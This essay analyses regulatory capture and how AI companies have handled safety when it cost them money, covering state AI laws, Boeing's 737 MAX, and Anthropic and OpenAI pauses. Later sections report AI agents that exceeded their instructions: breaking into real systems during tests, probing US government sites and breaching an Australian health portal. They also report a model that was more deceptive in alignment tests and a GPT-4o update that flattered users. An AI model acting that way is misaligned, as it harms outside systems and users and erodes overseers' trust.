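In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Governments can force people to do things, which no company can, and Stigler expected industries to try to use that power. They might seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on rival products or help with fixing prices. He thought they would often prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because cash would attract newcomers who would take a share of it.

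The agency that regulated American airlines hadn't allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to lorries, Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Voters put up with rules that favor companies at their expense because each voter loses so little. Stigler wrote that limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 each. Few people would write to a senator about $25, but an oil company could afford to employ someone to lobby full-time. ProMarket (2021) lists the usual ways companies influence politicians: lobbying, paying for election campaigns, and giving politicians jobs when they leave office.

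Officials may also depend on a company for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this dependence makes AI especially prone to regulatory capture, because the technology changes quickly and a few rich companies understand it best. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". An essay in ProMarket argues that his famous line, that regulation is as a rule acquired by the industry, claims too much. It's hard to see how the lead industry acquired the rule that took lead out of petrol. Stigler did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

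A rule can both protect the public and favour large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Many small American banks closed after the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, and big drug companies can afford safety trials much more easily than small ones. That advantage isn't a reason for drug companies to skip the trials.

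### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators sometimes let companies inspect their own products. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus that burned less fuel. A completely new plane would have taken years, so Boeing put bigger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines sat higher and further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to lift the nose. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down.

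MCAS took its readings from one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far as before. If the sensor failed, MCAS could now force the nose down repeatedly in ordinary flight.

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off every plane if the training proved necessary. A Boeing pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to leave the MCAS flight-control software out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who set the training rules didn't know that Boeing had made the software more powerful.

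About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on the agency's behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, and Boeing itself assessed the safety of the plane's MCAS flight-control software. In an internal survey that year, 39 per cent of the employees who answered reported undue pressure.

The FAA had reasons to delegate. It later estimated that doing all the work itself would take another 10,000 employees and $1.8 billion. American airlines were also very safe, with one passenger killed in an accident in the nine years before the first MAX crash. But Boeing and its allies had pushed for more delegation, and Congress passed a law in October 2018 that made it easier. The FAA's head of safety at the time had left the agency to work for the aerospace industry's lobby group, then returned four years later.

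On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots, who had never heard of the software, fought it until the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 more people, bringing the total to 346. China grounded the plane the next day. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world had.

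US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing about $20 billion, not counting lost orders. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Only $244 million of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest went to airlines. The chief executive lost his job but left with about $62 million. A jury acquitted the one pilot who went on trial, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against the company at the Justice Department's request.

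Airlines had ordered about 5,000 of the planes. If every buyer had demanded Southwest's discount, simulator training would have cost Boeing $5 billion. Avoiding the training made commercial sense only if doing so raised the chance of losing $20 billion by less than 25 percentage points. Boeing's managers surely thought the added risk was much smaller. Somebody outside the company should have checked whether they were right, but the FAA had left most of the checking to Boeing's staff.

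### California and New York

American AI laws also largely leave companies to write their own safety rules, which they then have to follow. California nearly enacted a stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, even for a first violation.

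The Obsolete Newsletter reported in December 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Meta had fought the bill, while Elon Musk had supported it. Anthropic asked for changes. In a letter Weil describes, it objected to penalties before any harm had occurred and wanted to rely on holding companies responsible for "actual catastrophes". Weil replied that this couldn't work for extinction, which Anthropic's chief executive had warned about. The legislature weakened the bill, and Anthropic then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

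A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. It requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, report on their new models, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Legislators had dropped a requirement for outside audits from an earlier draft, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

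New York's RAISE Act became weaker in the same way. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to SB 53 and signed it in December 2025. Companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and the fines are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

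### The Illinois liability shield

In February 2026 an Illinois state senator introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which would have protected AI companies from lawsuits over catastrophes. The bill defines a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by an AI system that does something criminal on its own. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and had followed the protocol before release, could have been liable for such harm only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly.

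SB 3444 would have reversed the usual incentive by shielding companies from liability for larger harms. Suppose a company is careless but not reckless, and a terrorist uses its model to make a weapon. Victims could sue if the weapon injured 99 people, but the company would owe nothing if it injured 100. Price-Anderson also limits what a company pays, but it requires the industry to provide $16.3 billion first, while SB 3444 would have required only that companies publish some documents on a website.

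*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses get the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil found it "pretty indefensible", and another law professor, Anat Lior, noted that the law doesn't usually require proof of recklessness to hold people liable for very dangerous activities.

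A critic quoted in Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) said that 90 per cent of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The critic's own organisation ran the poll, and few people would say yes if asked whether any company should be exempt from liability. The bill still did not advance, and its official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May.

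A week later the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. It follows the California and New York laws and has the same $500 million threshold (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). But it adds yearly independent audits, and its safety frameworks must cover the risks of models that a company uses only internally (BillTrack50).

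| Bill | Outcome | Outside audits? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | No |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled, May 2026 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | Yes, every year |

Audits can fail for the same reason as Boeing's inspections. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. In an experiment with 473 factories, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. So it matters a great deal who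 picks and pays AI auditors.

### Money, Washington and Brussels

In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund backed by more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund wanted one national set of AI rules instead of separate rules in each state. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

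In Stigler's theory, voters lose to industry partly because nobody pays to speak for them. Here an AI company, Anthropic, was paying the side that wanted regulation, which should make it harder for the industry to get its way. But people who want strict regulation may not want to depend on Anthropic for it.

The industry's complaint about fifty different laws is reasonable, since a company can't easily train a separate model for each state. Congress could solve this with a national law at least as strict as the state laws. So far, federal politicians have mostly tried to remove the state laws first. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate struck this out 99 to 1 on 1 July. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. When Pritzker signed SB 315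 the following July, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests".

The European Union has delayed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. An amendment moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Dozens of large European companies had asked for a delay, but officials also had a good reason to agree, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The delay matters less for catastrophes because the Act's separate duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025.

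In Washington, the companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

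Voluntary promises can still be useful, because they can start quickly and a company that breaks a public promise may embarrass itself in front of customers and recruits. But on this timetable the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, and a company that finds its promise too expensive can drop it without paying a fine.

### Weaker rules, or fewer rivals?

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture can mean nearly opposite things. Some mean that the companies get rules weakened, as OpenAI tried to do with liability in Illinois. Others mean that the leading companies want strict rules because small rivals couldn't afford to follow them. David Sacks made this kind of charge against Dario Amodei's plan for a slowdown. Critics of SB 315 said it "picks winners" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*).

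*The Obsolete Newsletter* looked at what the heads of the biggest technology companies had said about the danger of AI and found that, apart from Musk, they had mostly played it down or ignored it. This is evidence against the popular charge that AI executives talk about extinction to scare governments into protecting them. If fear of AI helped these companies, most of their leaders should have been spreading it. Altman warned about extinction in 2015 but had become much more cheerful by 2024, as regulation became a real possibility.

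SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are also poorly suited to keeping out start-ups, because they place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A leading company that wanted to keep newcomers out would want a much lower threshold. The critics have a stronger case about companies just above the threshold, for which a yearly audit would be a much heavier expense than for the leaders.

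So far, the record looks much more like companies weakening rules than like leading companies using them to shut out rivals. SB 1047 lost some of its enforcement and then failed, and the fines in the RAISE Act fell by 90%. But none of these laws requires a licence, the kind of rule that most worried Stigler. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models could keep out rivals in a way that a requirement to publish a safety plan can't.

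The best evidence of whether a company wants weak rules or wants to keep out rivals would be the changes it requests in private. A company that wants weak rules will ask for smaller fines, longer deadlines and the right to choose its own auditor. One that wants to keep out rivals will ask for lower thresholds, expensive paperwork for every developer, or an exemption for models already on the market. Share prices could also be evidence. When a strict bill looks likely to pass, the leading companies' shares should fall if investors expect the bill to cost those companies money, and rise if investors expect it to protect them from competition.

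After a law takes effect, outsiders can count the new companies that reach the frontier and check whether the regulator fines or refuses any large company. New companies could also stop appearing because training has become too expensive, so comparing countries with and without the law would help. The minimum standards due in January offer an earlier test, if the White House publishes what each company asked for.

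## How have AI companies behaved when safety cost them money?

AI companies still make most of their own safety decisions. Since 2025 they have sometimes held back a model and sometimes cut corners on safety. Restraint is better evidence of good intentions when it costs the company more, but even costly restraint may do little to reduce the danger.

### Six weeks, two weeks and a rise in the share price

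On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that someone could copy to obtain the model. Anthropic may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others out of the teams that build its models.

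Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

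The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long these steps would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate for the six-week training delay is two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is shorter than the delay because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than a November run could have.

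The 14-day wait does more, if Anthropic keeps it up. Lifland expects it to postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delays accumulate because the wait applies to each new AI model, but the total is small because researchers can keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly behind.

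Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and 37 days is about a tenth of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to about 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström decided that 85 km/h would have been a more accurate figure for Amodei's proposal.

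These estimates measure how much later powerful AI will arrive, but Anthropic had other reasons for the delay too. If the extra six weeks stop a thief from copying the next model, they will have been worthwhile even if they delay superintelligence by only three days.

The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's shareholders. The shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, a gain of at least $70 billion for a company worth more than $1 trillion. Investors may have thought that a safer model would sell better, or that a company that restrains itself will face milder laws. They may also have been reacting to rumours over the weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Either way, the announcement is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a loss.

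Anthropic could still lose part of its lead by pausing pretraining for six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its rivals would lose half its lead in six weeks. But one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic might settle the question, if they are free to publish what they find.

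### What Anthropic has given up before

Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or a large part of its commercial lead, for its mission. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when it was taking in about $5 billion a year.

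In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude and calling the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic gained some public admiration, but it would be hard to argue that it refused for the money. Within hours of the government's response, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

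Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed by Anthropic's overall record. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in training have mostly come after something went wrong. In the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it halted some training and moved resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In late September it stopped training its newest models, hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses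 training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In alignment tests, the model was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in order to finish a task, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

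This is better evidence of restraint than a delay to a model that doesn't exist yet, because OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra and could have been selling it within weeks. But caution may simply have been good business. Few customers want an agent that deceives them. Beaumont (2026) also notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, so another scandal would have been badly timed. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

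### Released first, reported later

Companies usually publish a safety report with a new model, saying which dangers they tested for and what they found. In 2025 several of them released the model first:

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at launch |
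| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 |

Google called its release experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and didn't need a report. A late report meant that nobody outside the company could check the test results before millions of people had access to the model, even if the company had run the tests. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety promises it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before.

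Testing may also have become shorter. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient. Both could be true, but a company in a hurry has an incentive to believe that a shorter test is just as good.

### Permission to follow a careless rival

Some companies have also written exceptions into their promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI reduce those safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

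This exception turns the incremental-risk argument into company policy. If a rival already sells a model that can help a terrorist, a second such model may add little danger. But several companies could use the exception at once. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, and one reckless company releases a model at 30. Four rivals at 90 could each drop to 31 and still be more protective than the reckless one. Each could say it had added little to the danger, but a criminal would now have five weakly guarded models to try instead of one.

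Anthropic's policy used to include a promise to stop if the company couldn't make its models safe enough, with a similar exception in a footnote. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues in the new text that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". TIME reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

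The argument is reasonable, but it would also suit a company that only wanted to keep selling. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals, which counts in its favour. But in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it had relaxed its rules so that the security level required for the model no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

California's SB 53 now holds companies to their own safety frameworks, so a company that wrote an exception into its framework can use that exception without breaking its commitments or the law.

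### Tests that reached real systems

Some of the precautions that failed in 2026 should have been cheap. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and *The Indian Express*.

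Probably no one at these companies weighed the cost of isolating a test against the damage from a break-in. Checking that the test was isolated would have cost almost nothing compared with training the model. The managers who turned off the refrigeration at Bhopal probably didn't make that kind of comparison either.

Victims of AI incidents may not learn of them for months. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, *Fortune* reported. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Information Age*, an Australian technology magazine.

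Either OpenAI knew about the breach in June and went about three months without telling a foreign government, or its monitoring had missed a break-in by its own agent. Laws with reporting deadlines deal better with secrecy than with poor monitoring. California's 15-day deadline, for example, starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors poorly may never have anything to report.

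Since July, OpenAI has at least disclosed cases that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Condon describes one from the summer in which its agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being instructed to. OpenAI warned the agency even though no secrets got out.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

A company has its strongest commercial reason to be careful when its own customers are at risk. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version praised almost everything. Users posted examples of it admiring absurd business ideas and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

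On 2 May, OpenAI explained publicly that it had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the model learned to agree. In trials before the launch, users seemed to prefer the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

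*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users in the trial were also more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. This looked like good news, although OpenAI should have treated it as a warning.

OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use and distress could go together. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published a four-week experiment with almost 1,000 people, in which those who spent the most time with ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonely, because lonely people may use it more.

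In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Most of them might have been just as unwell without ChatGPT. But the *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to it, three of whom died. Several families have sued OpenAI, which denies that it caused the deaths.

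The company did make flattery a reason to block a launch, and it added parental controls and reminders to take a break. It also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that it says reduced bad answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it gave the old model back to paying users within days. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. In October 2025, according to the *Times*, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

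OpenAI did not want to hurt its customers, and it could see their conversations, but it would have learned very little about harm from its sales figures. If a more flattering model kept 1 per cent of 800 million users from leaving, that would be 8 million people. Judged by sales, the update could still look like a great success even if the company lost every user with signs of psychosis.

### Can a careful company stay at the front?

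On one view, it would make little difference in the long run if Amodei and Altman both sincerely put safety first. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive competition by making profits, whatever their managers intend. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and most of the money comes from investors who want a return. On this view, a company that gives up profit for safety will attract less money, buy fewer chips and fall behind. After a few rounds, only companies that maximise profit will be left at the frontier.

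OpenAI's history fits this argument quite well. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, found that donations wouldn't pay for the computing power it wanted, and in 2019 set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape", and they want an international organisation that could help slow AI development when necessary. In the same post, they name an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals.

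But Alchian's argument doesn't show that a company has to maximize its profits. Competition removes firms that run out of money, but a firm that earns a little less than it could may survive. Suppose one company grows by 50 per cent a year and a more careful rival grows by 45 per cent. After five years, the careful company will be about 16 per cent smaller. In most industries it would survive comfortably. It would be in trouble only if a small lead could become permanent, which might happen if the first company to automate its own research then improved faster than its rivals could.

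Caution can also attract money and talent. Anthropic has presented itself as the careful company from the beginning, and it has reached the front of the field. Amodei admits that his strategy of setting a good example works best for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks the example isn't worth the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

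It's hard to tell from the outside whether a company has given in to this pressure. One of the readers who discussed the six-week delay imagined somebody who thinks AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if his own company builds it quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. That person would keep racing even if he cared nothing for money, so he would behave much like a profit-maximiser until he had to choose between a safer model and a more profitable one.

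### Who could say no?

Employees could refuse to build something dangerous, but most of them own shares in the company. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. A researcher with $5 million of shares could lose $500,000 if her objections led the company to cancel a model and the shares fell by a tenth as a result.

Some employees speak up regardless. At frontier AI companies, 1,386 employees have now signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter calling for tools to slow AI development. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI apologised and said it wouldn't take back anyone's shares.

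Employees' shares may have helped defeat the best-known attempt to overrule a frontier AI company's leader. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which controlled the business and had no duty to make money for investors, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. They also objected because the board had barely explained its decision and many of them admired Altman. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but that authority had little effect once the staff could rebuild the company somewhere else.

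OpenAI's unusual structure did change a later decision. In December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene because OpenAI had started as a charity. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in charge.

Under the final arrangement, completed in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the business. It also appoints the business's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a natural case for using this power, but Beaumont attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, so it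 doesn't show that the foundation overruled anyone.

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic has been since it began. The directors of such a company must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This gives them legal protection if they turn down a profit, but doesn't oblige them to do so in any particular case. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for failing to balance these interests, though members of the public can still sue over harm they have suffered.

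Anthropic kept unusual controls when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Fortune* described the controls set out in the company's October filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share, held through the seven founders' holding company, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The founders lose this control if the number of them in that company stays below three for 90 days.

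The filing therefore showed that public shareholders wouldn't be able to force Anthropic to prioritize either profit or safety over the other.

For most decisions, the founders' motives will matter more than the shareholders' wishes. In his September essay, Amodei says that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit". The founders have also each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and can do so without losing their vote. The pledge leaves them with less to gain personally from a higher share price, though they might still want the price to rise so that they could give away more.

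The trust is not publicly known to have ever overruled the founders, who themselves wanted the November delay. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its old promise to stop. TIME reported that the board approved the new policy unanimously, and the trust had chosen some of the directors. Those directors may have been persuaded that a lone pause would achieve little. The trust may also tend to choose people who think like the founders, in which case it would rarely need to overrule them.
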